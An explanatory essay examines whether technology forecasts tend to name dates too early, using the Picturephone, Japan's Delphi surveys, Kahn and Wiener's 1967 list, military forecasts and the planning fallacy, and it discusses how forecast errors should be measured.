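# Expecting transformative technological change too soon, and what that does to long-term plans

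## What it means to expect a change too soon

Forecasts of new technology usually include a date, and people plan around it. A ministry funds a research programme with that date in mind, and a thirty-year-old uses it to decide how much to put into a pension. The date matters most for a transformative change, meaning a technological change large enough to alter how most people live and work, as the Industrial Revolution did. If forecasters regularly predict such changes too early, many long-term plans are based on the wrong date.

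In 1970 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, introduced an improved Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small black-and-white screen. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the Pittsburgh launch, the city had 33 sets. AT&T postponed its expected date for general home use to the 1990s, which was still too early, and in 1973 it gave up marketing the service nationally.

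Wilbur Wright made the opposite mistake, expecting a change too late. In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider trials, he told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years, according to his own later account in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. (Other accounts differ. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, Wilbur ruled out flight only within their lifetime, and Orville remembered him saying a thousand years.) The brothers flew in December 1903, so Wilbur was wrong by almost half a century, even though few people alive in 1901 knew more about the problem than he did.

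The claim to test is that AT&T's error is the more typical one, and that people often expect a technology that would remake society to arrive sooner than it does, with many expecting to see it themselves. The philosopher Nicholas Agar and his co-authors use the term "horizon bias" for the belief that what technology could do, it will do soon. The writer Kevin Kelly's Maes-Garreau law says that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. People currently argue most about forecasts of advanced AI. Neither the videophone nor the aeroplane of 1903 was a transformative change in the sense above, but they are useful examples because their dates are on record, and errors can't be counted until it is clear which date a forecast was about.

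### Four meanings of "arrival"

A forecaster who predicts the year a technology will arrive may mean any of four events. The first is invention, when somebody shows that the technology works. The second is first use, when people outside the laboratory can use it for their own purposes. The third is wide use, when a large share of the population has adopted it, and the forecaster has to choose how large that share must be. The fourth is large social effect, when people live or work differently because of the technology. Decades can pass between invention and large social effect.

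Video calling went through all four. Engineers were sending pictures one way in the 1920s (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*), and in April 1930 AT&T showed reporters a two-way link between two of its buildings in New York. Several later services could count as the first use. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* mentions a primitive public service in Germany in the late 1930s, which the Nazis closed in 1940. AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington in June 1964, at $16 to $27 for three minutes, and its Pittsburgh service for subscribers began on 30 June 1970.

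Then very little happened for a long time. Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) reports that 19% of American adults had tried a video call by the summer of 2010. By 2021, Pew found that 81% had made one since the start of the pandemic. The social effect came at about the same time, when the pandemic moved board meetings, children's play dates and much else onto screens, and some of that change lasted. HispanicAd's *As telework continues for many U.S. workers* reports a January 2022 survey in which 56% of those who could do their jobs mainly from home often used online platforms to connect with co-workers.

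To compare these dates with a forecast, take forecast error to be the actual date minus the forecast date. A positive number means the forecast was too early and a negative number means it was too late. Wilbur Wright's fifty years pointed to 1951, so his error was 1903 − 1951, or −48 years. Now imagine someone in 1925 who wrote that video calling would arrive in 1930. (The example is invented, but Gizmodo notes that forecasters of the 1920s did place the videophone just over the horizon.)

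| Meaning of arrival | Event | Year | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AT&T's two-way demonstration in New York | 1930 | 0 |
| First use | AT&T's commercial booths in three cities | 1964 | +34 |
| Wide use | Half of American adults have made a video call | between 2010 and 2021 | +80 to +91 |
| Large social effect | The pandemic moves meetings and visits onto video | 2020 | +90 |

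The same prediction can be exactly right or ninety years early, depending on what counts as first use. If the German service counts, the error falls from +34 years to less than ten.

AT&T's own forecast of a million Picturephone subscribers raises a further difficulty, because the service never came close to that number. By Gizmodo's count it had 100 subscribers in 1973 and nine in 1977, though other accounts put the peak nearer 500. People eventually adopted video calling through software on phones and computers they already owned. Read literally, the forecast failed. If it is read more loosely as a million Americans making video calls, it came true at some point before 2010, since 19% of adults is tens of millions of people, and the error is under thirty years. A scorer has to pick one of these readings, and that choice can affect the measured error more than any bias in the forecaster.

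Some forecasting exercises define in advance what it means for a technology to arrive. Since the early 1970s Japan has run large Delphi surveys, in which experts estimate dates anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. For its *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) put 858 topics to some 2,300 researchers, engineers and other experts and asked for two dates on each. The first was for "technological realization", when the technical means to perform the function are complete, and the second was for "social application", when the technology can be used in products and services. Earlier surveys had included the stage in the topic itself. For example, they asked experts to date the "practical application" of measures against the spread of cancer, while the 2005 questionnaire referred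 only to "effective technology" for that purpose.

That is an improvement, but both dates come early in the process. NISTEP defined social application as something close to first use, in whichever country got there first unless a topic specified otherwise. An expert could be right about both dates for a technology that has changed hardly anybody's life. Transformative change is defined by the fourth meaning, but much of the forecasting record concerns the first two. Readers can also add their own error, for example by hearing that a fusion plant will run by 2035 and expecting cheap electricity that year.

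### Forecasts that have not come true yet

In the early 1970s, cancer researchers expected to defeat the disease within five years, as Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) recount in *How to Think about Progress*. The error on that forecast is now close to fifty years and still growing. A forecast like this is unresolved because the event has not happened yet, so we know only the minimum size of the error.

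Averaging the error only over forecasts whose events have happened can be badly misleading. Suppose that ten forecasts all name 2015 and that someone scores them in 2025. Six of the events have happened, on average one year late, which looks like excellent forecasting. But the other four have not happened, so each is already at least 10 years late, and the average error over all ten is at least (6 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 4.6 years. If the four still have not happened by 2035, that minimum rises to 8.6 years. If one of them never happens, the average is infinite.

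The median works better when some of the predicted events haven't happened yet. For example, six of ten forecasts might have known errors of −2, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 years, which average 1 year. The other four are unresolved, but their errors are already at least 10 years, so they come last when all ten are sorted. The fifth and sixth values are 2 and 4, so the median error is 3 years, whenever, or if ever, the remaining four events happen. This method works whenever more than half of the events have occurred and the unresolved errors are already larger than the middle ones.

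Leaving out unresolved forecasts can also create the opposite illusion, that forecasters are too cautious. Someone who looks in 2025 at forecasts for 2040, and counts only the events that have already happened, will find only early arrivals. The remaining events could still come up to 15 years early, on time or late, so we know almost nothing about the error in those forecasts.

When Japan ran its ninth Delphi survey in 2009 and 2010, evaluators reviewed the topics from the first five, which dated from 1970 to 1991. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% had come true at least in part, though the evaluators had some latitude in deciding what counted as partly true. An average error for the realised topics alone would leave out the other 30% or so, which probably include many of the experts' largest errors.

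### A single date and a spread of dates

Two forecasters can both predict a transformative change in 2045 but disagree about how early or late it might come, which matters a great deal for planning. One thinks there is a 10% chance of the change by 2042 and a 90% chance by 2048. The other thinks there is a 10% chance of it by 2030 and a 10% chance that it still won't have happened by 2120. Someone who believes the first forecaster can plan for the 2040s, while someone who believes the second has to be ready both for the change within a few years and for a whole life without it.

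A single date also leaves it unclear whether the forecaster meant the most likely year, the average, or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. These can be far apart, because the change cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late. Suppose that each year, if a change has not yet happened, it has about a 3.4% chance of happening. The median wait is then 20 years. The most likely single year is the first, because the change can happen in a later year only if it has not happened before then. The average wait is about 29 years, because a few very long waits pull it up, and there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 40 years.

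Average error can therefore be a misleading measure of bias. A forecaster who understood that process perfectly and gave the median each time would be about nine years too early on average, even though half of the events would come before the stated date. So a positive average error does not show that forecasters expect events too soon, even if it properly includes the unresolved cases. To judge that, the scorer also needs to know what kind of date they gave, such as a median or a mean.

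For the same reason, a 50% date that passes without the event does not by itself show bias. Half of all well-judged 50% dates should pass that way. A long run of such misses would be stronger evidence. In the example of ten forecasts for 2015, with the errors listed above, only two events had happened by the end of that year. If all ten had been well-judged 50% dates with independent outcomes, eight or more misses would occur between 5% and 6% of the time, which is grounds for suspicion. But outcomes in technology are seldom independent. One recession can delay several projects at once, and a hundred experts' dates for the same event all depend on a single outcome.

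Delphi surveys don't collect a full spread of possible dates from each expert. In 2005 NISTEP's experts chose one band of years for each date, from 2006–2010 out to "2036 or later", or answered that it would not happen or that they did not know. The resulting distribution shows how opinions vary across experts, and it could be narrow even if every expert was very unsure. Repeating the question tends to narrow it further. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that a repeat round narrowed the range of predicted dates for around half of the topics and moved the date two or three years later for about a fifth. Experts' answers draw closer together once they have seen each other's, so it would be a mistake to read the narrower range as greater knowledge.

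### Amara's law

Discussions of hasty forecasts nearly always include Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara, an engineer who died at the end of 2007, was for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation (Boing Boing, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP*, 2008).

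It is unclear when or where Amara first stated the law. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives the year as 1978. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984 and thinks it first appeared in some report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara did not name the law, was uncomfortable with the name, and considered the idea an obvious rule of thumb. The idea was in circulation before 1978. In a 1965 book that Futility Closet also quotes, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a very similar thought "a modern maxim", with one year as the short run and five or ten as the long run.

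The economist Shane Greenstein gives reasons for both halves of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). Early on, engineers overlook the dull obstacles between a working product and its users, such as procurement rules, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their existing routines. Later, thousands of firms experiment and copy one another, and the results build up in ways nobody could have foreseen from the prototype. His main example is digital music. MP3 compression worked, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted music online, but there were no licences or payment systems to support a business. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how the industry makes and sells music.

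Amara's law is about the size of a technology's effects at a given time, whereas expecting a change too soon is an error about when an effect of a given size arrives. If we plot the expected and actual effects as rising curves over time, then under Amara's law the expected curve starts above the actual one and later crosses below it. (Ridley guesses that they cross after about fifteen years.) Effects smaller than the level at the crossing therefore arrive later than people expected, and larger ones arrive sooner. Taken literally, the law implies that people expect transformative change too late, because such change is by definition among the largest effects.

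Video calling fits both halves of Amara's law quite well. AT&T expected a million Picturephone subscribers by 1980. Some time after 2000, when that forecast had clearly failed, the Invention & Technology article called video calls "a niche product at best". By 2021, four in five Americans had used a video call within about the past year. But Amara didn't specify how many years the short run or the long run lasts, so people can fit the law to almost any history after the fact. Testing whether people expect change too soon requires forecasts that named a date that has since passed.

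## How accurate dated technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts after their dates passed and counted how many came true. They report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from how they scored the forecasts. Under some scoring rules, the only errors a researcher can find are predictions that something would happen sooner than it did.

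### Did it happen by the date?

One of the most famous lists of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It names 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The top two ratings were for forecasts that had come true, and the third was "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating fell within the top two points, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

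The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. The bottom four included the use of nuclear explosives for mining and two forms of human hibernation, one lasting hours or days and the other months or years.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, but also that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser also points to a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they considered each of the main hundred more likely than those, they gave each a probability above 83% and should have expected more than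 83 successes. They got about 45, which is far too few to be explained by the misses expected when forecasters name a date they consider 50% likely.

Brandes (2009) found a shortfall in Britain too. Experts on three panels of a national Delphi survey expected about two-thirds of their statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had come true by 2006. Some of the shortfall may have arisen without overoptimism, since the experts may have been giving dates by which they thought a development had a 50% chance of happening.

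Military forecasts did much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Most gave a 1 to the forecast of a robotic ground scout vehicle and 0.5 to the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

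The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a promising direction for research, whether or not anybody had built the system.

The test was lenient in counting a system as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. That standard is close to invention or first use, and an army could meet it without changing how it fights. The test was stricter in other ways. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if the research goes well" became a flat prediction, and they published the scores two years before the deadline. They also had an interest in the result, since both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and they conclude that such forecasts can guide long-term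 research spending.

None of these three checks could have shown that forecasters expected a technology too late. If something due by 2000 had been on sale by 1975, Albright's judges would have marked the forecast correct. Technologies missing from the list were not counted against forecasters either. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own study and consider failing to foresee a weapon just as serious as a false alarm about one.

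### Dates that slip and dates that come early

Japan's Delphi surveys cover far more topics, with 644 in the first survey and 1,149 in the fifth. Their overall success rate is about 70%, but it reveals very little about whether the predicted dates were accurate. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that the evaluators did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it was often hard to tell when a topic had been realised. A topic from the first survey could therefore be realised twenty years late and still count as a success.

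The Institute for Future Engineering also reports what evaluators found about 20 years after each survey, so the surveys can at least be compared over similar periods.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
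| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Changes in the questions may explain some of the apparent decline in the Japanese experts' accuracy in the third column. Short-range topics made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. The later surveys also asked more often about wide use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so evaluators tended to mark those topics as partly realised. Some topics had dates more than 20 years away, so they weren't due yet.

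Evaluators in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reviewed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again judged about 70% to be fully or partly realised.

The dates of individual topics are more informative. In the survey published in 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer cells from spreading by 1993. The next three surveys asked about it in two different fields and got 1999 and 2003, then 2002 and 2005, then 2007 and 2011. The ninth, published in 2010, put the technique in 2023 and general clinical use in 2032. So for more than thirty years the answer stayed somewhere between 13 and 22 years away. Traffic control systems for large cities slipped in much the same way, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. (Each of these is still only one late technology, however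 many surveys asked about it.)

Other topics went unrealised because people found another way to get the same result. Respondents to the fifth survey expected a network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to link almost every country by 2004. The evaluators marked the topic unrealised because an alternative technology had emerged. Counting it as a forecast that was too early would be somewhat misleading, since people in 2004 could send data around the world. Evaluators cited alternative technologies most often in communications and electronics.

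Some technologies also arrived earlier than forecast. Yokoo reports that, 20 years after a survey, 20% to 30% of the topics that experts had expected to come true later than that had already done so at least in part. In the best example, experts in the sixth survey predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell by 2015. Researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered and 18 years before the forecast date. Yokoo partly blames the Delphi method, because it reports the middle of the experts' opinions and so hides the views of the few who see a breakthrough coming.

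Dolly was a clear case, but many of the other early arrivals weren't. Thirteen topics from the fifth survey were counted as arriving more than five years early, though the evaluators had marked all of them as only partly realised. They included an understanding of ageing that doctors would apply in anti-ageing therapy and a set of measures that would balance the Earth's heat budget. Calling either of these partly realised by the end of 2009 was generous, and such lenient marking raises the 70% figure.

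### Counting errors in both directions

To find out whether forecasts tend to predict events too early or too late, a scorer has to count both kinds of error. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counting a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, that means any time from 2007 to 2013. According to Kott and Perconti, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, and 14% of longer ones did.

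Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to predict events too late as too early. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people generally expect technology too soon. Its strength depends on how the study treated forecasts of events that never happened.

Suppose that of 100 forecasts, all past their dates, thirty events came early, thirty came late and forty have not happened. The sixty that happened are perfectly balanced, but forecasters expected the event too soon in 70 of the 100 cases. Fye and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of "the time required for a prediction to come to pass", which sounds like a count of events with known arrival dates, though the wording doesn't settle it. If that is what they counted, the balance they found is compatible with a strong lean towards early dates. If they included the overdue events, it is good evidence that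 there was no lean, at least in the number of errors on each side. (The average error could still be positive, as it was for the median forecaster of the previous section.)

Cost forecasts also provide contrary evidence. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with actual costs and found that costs fell faster than the experts expected. An error in cost is also an error in time. If an expert expects a hypothetical battery to reach a certain price in 2030 and it gets there in 2022, the forecast error is −8 years. Savage, Davis and colleagues also note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that the actual cost or performance too often falls outside the ranges experts give.

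Experts have been too cautious about energy costs, yet most of the energy developments in Japan's Delphi surveys arrived late or not at all. One plausible explanation is that the questions differ. A cost forecast is usually about something firms already make, and any improvement in design or manufacturing can help lower its cost. A Delphi topic often describes one particular thing that doesn't exist yet. For example, respondents to Japan's fourth survey expected large amorphous silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% by 1998, and in the fifth survey the date moved to 2004. By the ninth survey, the topic no longer specified a material, and the date was 2019.

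### Why the scores are so far apart

Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% for long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study do not necessarily contradict each other. Fye and colleagues allow an error of up to 30% of the forecast's horizon. If a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would arrive in 2020, the margin would be six years, and they would accept any arrival from 2014 to 2026.

| The technology arrives in | Score under Kott and Perconti's rule | Score under Fye and colleagues' rule |
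|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Success | Failure |
| 2018 | Success | Success |
| 2025 | Failure | Success |
| Never | Failure | Failure |

A forecaster whose technologies all arrived in 2008 would score 100% under a rule that asks only whether they existed by the forecast date, and zero under a rule that also counts early arrival as an error. Both rules are reasonable for different purposes. An army planning for 2020 may only need to know whether a weapon will exist by then, while a company deciding when to build a factory loses money if the forecast is too early or too late.

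Scorers also have to decide how to interpret vague forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean access for thousands, millions or billions of people, and each reading puts the facility's arrival in a different decade. Albright left such questions to his judges, who disagreed most about the forecasts with the loosest wording. Japan's evaluators could rate a forecast "partly realised". Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest forecasts and reworded others.

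Fye and colleagues also screened out vague forecasts. Carie Mullins, a co-author, described an enlarged version of their data in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents, considered 2,092 of them clear enough to assess, and verified 1,055. That leaves about half of the usable forecasts without a verdict. Proving that something has happened is generally easier than proving that it hasn't, so the verified half may contain too many successes, although the totals don't show that it does.

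Albright's sample is cleaner in this respect, because he scored a complete list that Kahn and Wiener had fixed in 1967, but it comes from a single book. Other forecasters score themselves. The futurist's blog Hinesight gives a score of about 67% for its author and his colleagues, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions, with 3% wrong. The outside panel was harsher on Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, though the comparison isn't fair because the forecasts were different.

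A success rate means little unless we know roughly how hard the questions were. Anyone can do well by predicting that computers will get faster. Mullins found that six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but it is difficult to say what a random guess about the arrival of a technology would look like, and Open Philanthropy does not find the team's version convincing. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants and wanted to know how far ahead it could usefully plan, paid for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but found those results difficult to learn from too.

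In 1981 researchers collected 18 scenarios for mental health care, with predictions that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right thirty years later. Random guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The forecasters therefore probably had some skill, but this is weak evidence, since there were only 18 scenarios, all about a single health system, and their outcomes may well be connected.

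### Direction, size and field

On balance, the dates in technology forecasts have been too early, at least when the forecast is that something new will exist by a given year. Kahn and Wiener's list is the best evidence for this, because their stated confidence shows that they weren't just naming dates by which they thought each development had a 50% chance of happening. The tendency is much weaker than a collection of famous failures would suggest, and a clear answer about the overdue events in Fye and colleagues' data could strengthen it or nearly eliminate it.

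Much less is known about the size of the errors, because hardly anybody has measured them in years. One project that has is TechCast, which asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Its own checks, cited by Kott and Perconti, put the average error on ten-year forecasts at about three years in one direction and one in the other. Longer forecasts do worse, by more than the added time would explain. Fye and colleagues allow a wider margin for longer forecasts, so a 20-year forecast can succeed anywhere within a twelve-year span, but only 14% of forecasts beyond ten years succeeded. These findings don't support a rule of thumb such as "add ten years".

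The clearest pattern is that forecasts about computing and communications tended to be more accurate than those in other fields. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other groups. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, but could not explain why from their data. In Japan, a high share of information and communications topics were fully realised, while transport and energy topics did badly.

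Albright's explanation is that forecasters could extend a long trend in computing, since by 1967 computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts based on numbers were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would.

Albright's judges couldn't penalise dates that were too late, so an 80% success rate in computing doesn't mean the dates were right. The economist John Kay, looking back at the Hudson Institute's forecasts, argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than occurred. He adds that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them. The only exception he sees is electronics, where forecasters who projected that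 pace would have expected too little. Japan's life science topics are another exception. Experts dated 46 of them later than 2010, but evaluators judged 29 of those at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Energy and space each had only one or two early arrivals.

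## Why forecast dates tend to come out too early

Experts have tended to expect new technologies too soon and falls in energy costs too late, so no single bias can explain the whole record. Some of the proposed causes make forecasts too early, while others make them too late. The evidence is mostly indirect, drawn from students' assignments, construction projects and comparisons between groups of experts. Only a little comes from technology forecasts that somebody later checked.

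### People who work on the technology

The people who know a technology best are often the ones building it, which may make them too optimistic about it. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) looked for this bias in two national Delphi surveys, Germany's from 1993 and Austria's from 1998. According to *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany*, the German organisers translated most of the 1,150 topics from Japan's fifth survey and asked respondents when, between 1995 and 2020, each would come true. Respondents also rated their own expertise.

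The more people claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than academics or officials. Tichy argues that insiders are personally involved and underestimate the problems of making a technology practical and getting people to adopt it. For example, an engineer who has just solved the hardest technical problem in a new battery may not think much about the need to change fire regulations.

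Tichy found that experts were more optimistic about the least pioneering innovations, and about organisational ones, than about others. Perhaps these innovations need so little new science that most of the remaining work is adoption, which he thinks insiders overlook.

Most of the forecast dates were still in the future in 2002, so Tichy could compare experts' forecasts with each other but not with what happened. If top experts are more optimistic than everyone else, at least one group must be wrong on average, but the comparison doesn't show which. Many topics from Japan's fifth survey were still unrealised in 2009, which fits his reading but doesn't prove it. Tichy doesn't want to exclude specialists. He considers self-rating a sound way to choose experts, and recommends panels of people with different levels of knowledge and different employers.

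### Steps that nobody has listed yet

Horizon bias, Agar's term for the belief that what could happen will happen soon, also affects people who don't work in the field. In Project Syndicate's *Nicholas Agar Says More…*, he describes how people hear an attractive vision, such as a colony on Mars, and then a story about how to get there. Each step in the story is possible and comes with convincing technical detail, so they accept that it will all happen soon.

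A technology can be likely to arrive late even if each step toward it is likely to finish on time. Suppose it needs five steps, each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and a delay in one doesn't make delays in the others more likely. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who checks the steps one by one will correctly conclude that each will probably be on time, but the technology will be late about two times out of three. For an even chance of finishing on time, each step would need a probability of about 87%. If the plan leaves out two more steps, also at 80% each, the chance falls to 21%.

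The 33% figure assumes that the five steps are independent and all necessary. If a single budget decision settles all five, they succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as high as 80%. There may also be another route to the goal. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of being on time, the chance that at least one will be is about 55%. Multiplying probabilities along one imagined path can therefore make a technology look further away than it is, as it would have for anyone in 1990 who thought a worldwide data network had to run on ISDN.

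Cancer is Agar's main example of a step that people failed to see. In an article for Project Syndicate, he points out that doctors can already kill most of the cells in many tumours, but the survivors resist the treatment and multiply. A treatment that kills 99% of a tumour's cells is further from a cure than it sounds, because if the remaining 1% keep dividing, the tumour is back to its old size in fewer than seven doublings. Killing 99.9% delays this by only three or four more doublings.

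In the 1940s the physician Sidney Farber produced unprecedented but temporary remissions in leukaemia patients. In the 1990s Judah Folkman found that certain drugs could cut off a tumour's blood supply, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Two years later Watson admitted that he had been wrong and gave Folkman another two. Folkman said only that he could take good care of a mouse with cancer. He was doing the research and was more cautious than Watson, which is the reverse of what Tichy's findings would suggest.

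The essay *The AI Progress Paradox* argues more generally that people discover how hard some problems are only as they solve them. Driverless cars did well in a 2007 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and companies then invested billions. But engineers couldn't learn how a car would cope with windblown rubbish until it could stay in its lane, or how it would behave around fire engines until it had driven a great many miles. One car drove into wet concrete, and people found they could disable others by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Sixteen years after the competition, driverless cars had covered millions of miles but, according to the essay, still weren't ready for general use.

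Some forecasts, such as the Japanese experts' dates for stopping the spread of cancer, keep slipping even while the research goes well. This could be because each advance uncovers about as much new work as it completes, so the experts' estimate of the remaining time doesn't shrink.

The examples in Agar and the essay come from well-known disappointments, so they can't show how common such problems are. Some difficulties also turn out to be smaller than they looked. In the essay's example, people once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking in general before it could play chess, but programmers found a method that had very little to do with general intelligence. When Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues checked a foresight exercise on medical devices five years later, they found that some expected developments had not happened and that the experts had missed others. The researchers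 attribute these errors to the experts' difficulty in separating what a device is for from the technology it uses today.

Forecasters can only allow time for the steps they know about, and a step they have missed usually adds time. Selective memory may make this worse. Agar and colleagues argue that people remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing but forget most of the promises that failed. Anyone who judges a new promise by the old ones they remember is therefore leaving out most of the failures.

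### The planning fallacy

The best experimental evidence that forecast dates come out too early comes from people's forecasts of their own work. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar past projects did. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses, and a course coordinator recorded the actual dates. In another experiment, 104 students each named two tasks they meant to finish within a week, one academic and one not, such as mending a bicycle.

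| Task | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Other academic work | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Non-academic tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |

The averages leave out projects that were still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, including four theses, so the true delays were longer. On average, the students were 74% sure of their dates for academic work and 70% sure for other tasks, so they weren't just naming dates they considered 50% likely. The thesis students predicted they would need 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could, which was still a week less than the actual average.

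Buehler and colleagues asked another group of students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for how the work would go, 3% concerned possible problems, and 1% concerned past problems. In a further experiment, students recalled that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but still predicted that they would finish the next assignment much earlier than that. The early bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how the next assignment might go like the earlier ones. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate, because they were too late about as often as too early.

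*Backward planning* reports that other researchers have since found that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks will take. But these are tasks that people do themselves, while nobody is in charge of the arrival of a transformative technology. The final experiment by Buehler and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They asked 123 observers to predict when another student would finish an assignment, given information that included the deadline and the student's own prediction. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, an underestimate of 1.3 days. The observers, who were much more likely than the students to mention past experience and possible problems, predicted 8.5 days, an overestimate of 1.7.

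The planning fallacy probably applies to a laboratory director who predicts when her own team will make a breakthrough, or to AT&T's subscriber targets for a service it designed, built and sold. It gives much less reason to expect early dates from someone predicting what thousands of strangers will achieve. Forecasts don't always follow this pattern. Watson was observing somebody else's research, and his forecast was far too early. Wilbur Wright predicted that a problem he was working on himself would take fifty years, and it took two.

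Students also had deadlines, which technologies usually lack. In the one-week experiment, students with a deadline had an average of 12.9 days to finish, predicted they would take 5.9, and took 11.0. The deadline limited how late they could be, whereas a fusion researcher who misses a predicted date can keep working for decades.

A well-known remedy for the planning fallacy is to ignore the details of the plan and ask how long similar projects took. The essay *Planning Fallacy* points out that this works when a project is broadly similar to earlier ones. A city building a tram line can look up how long other tram lines took. But a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has very few precedents, and people who choose different ones will get very different dates.

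### Who makes forecasts and who pays for them

A field can produce early dates even if none of its members is biased. Suppose nine scientists estimate how long a change will take, and their answers are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 years. The average is 50 years, which happens to be correct. If only those who expect it within 40 years think the field is worth joining, the average inside the field is 25 years. Each of them made an honest estimate, but someone who surveys only the field will get a date 25 years too early. (In practice, of course, some people join because they know something that outsiders don't, and then the earlier dates may be better ones.)

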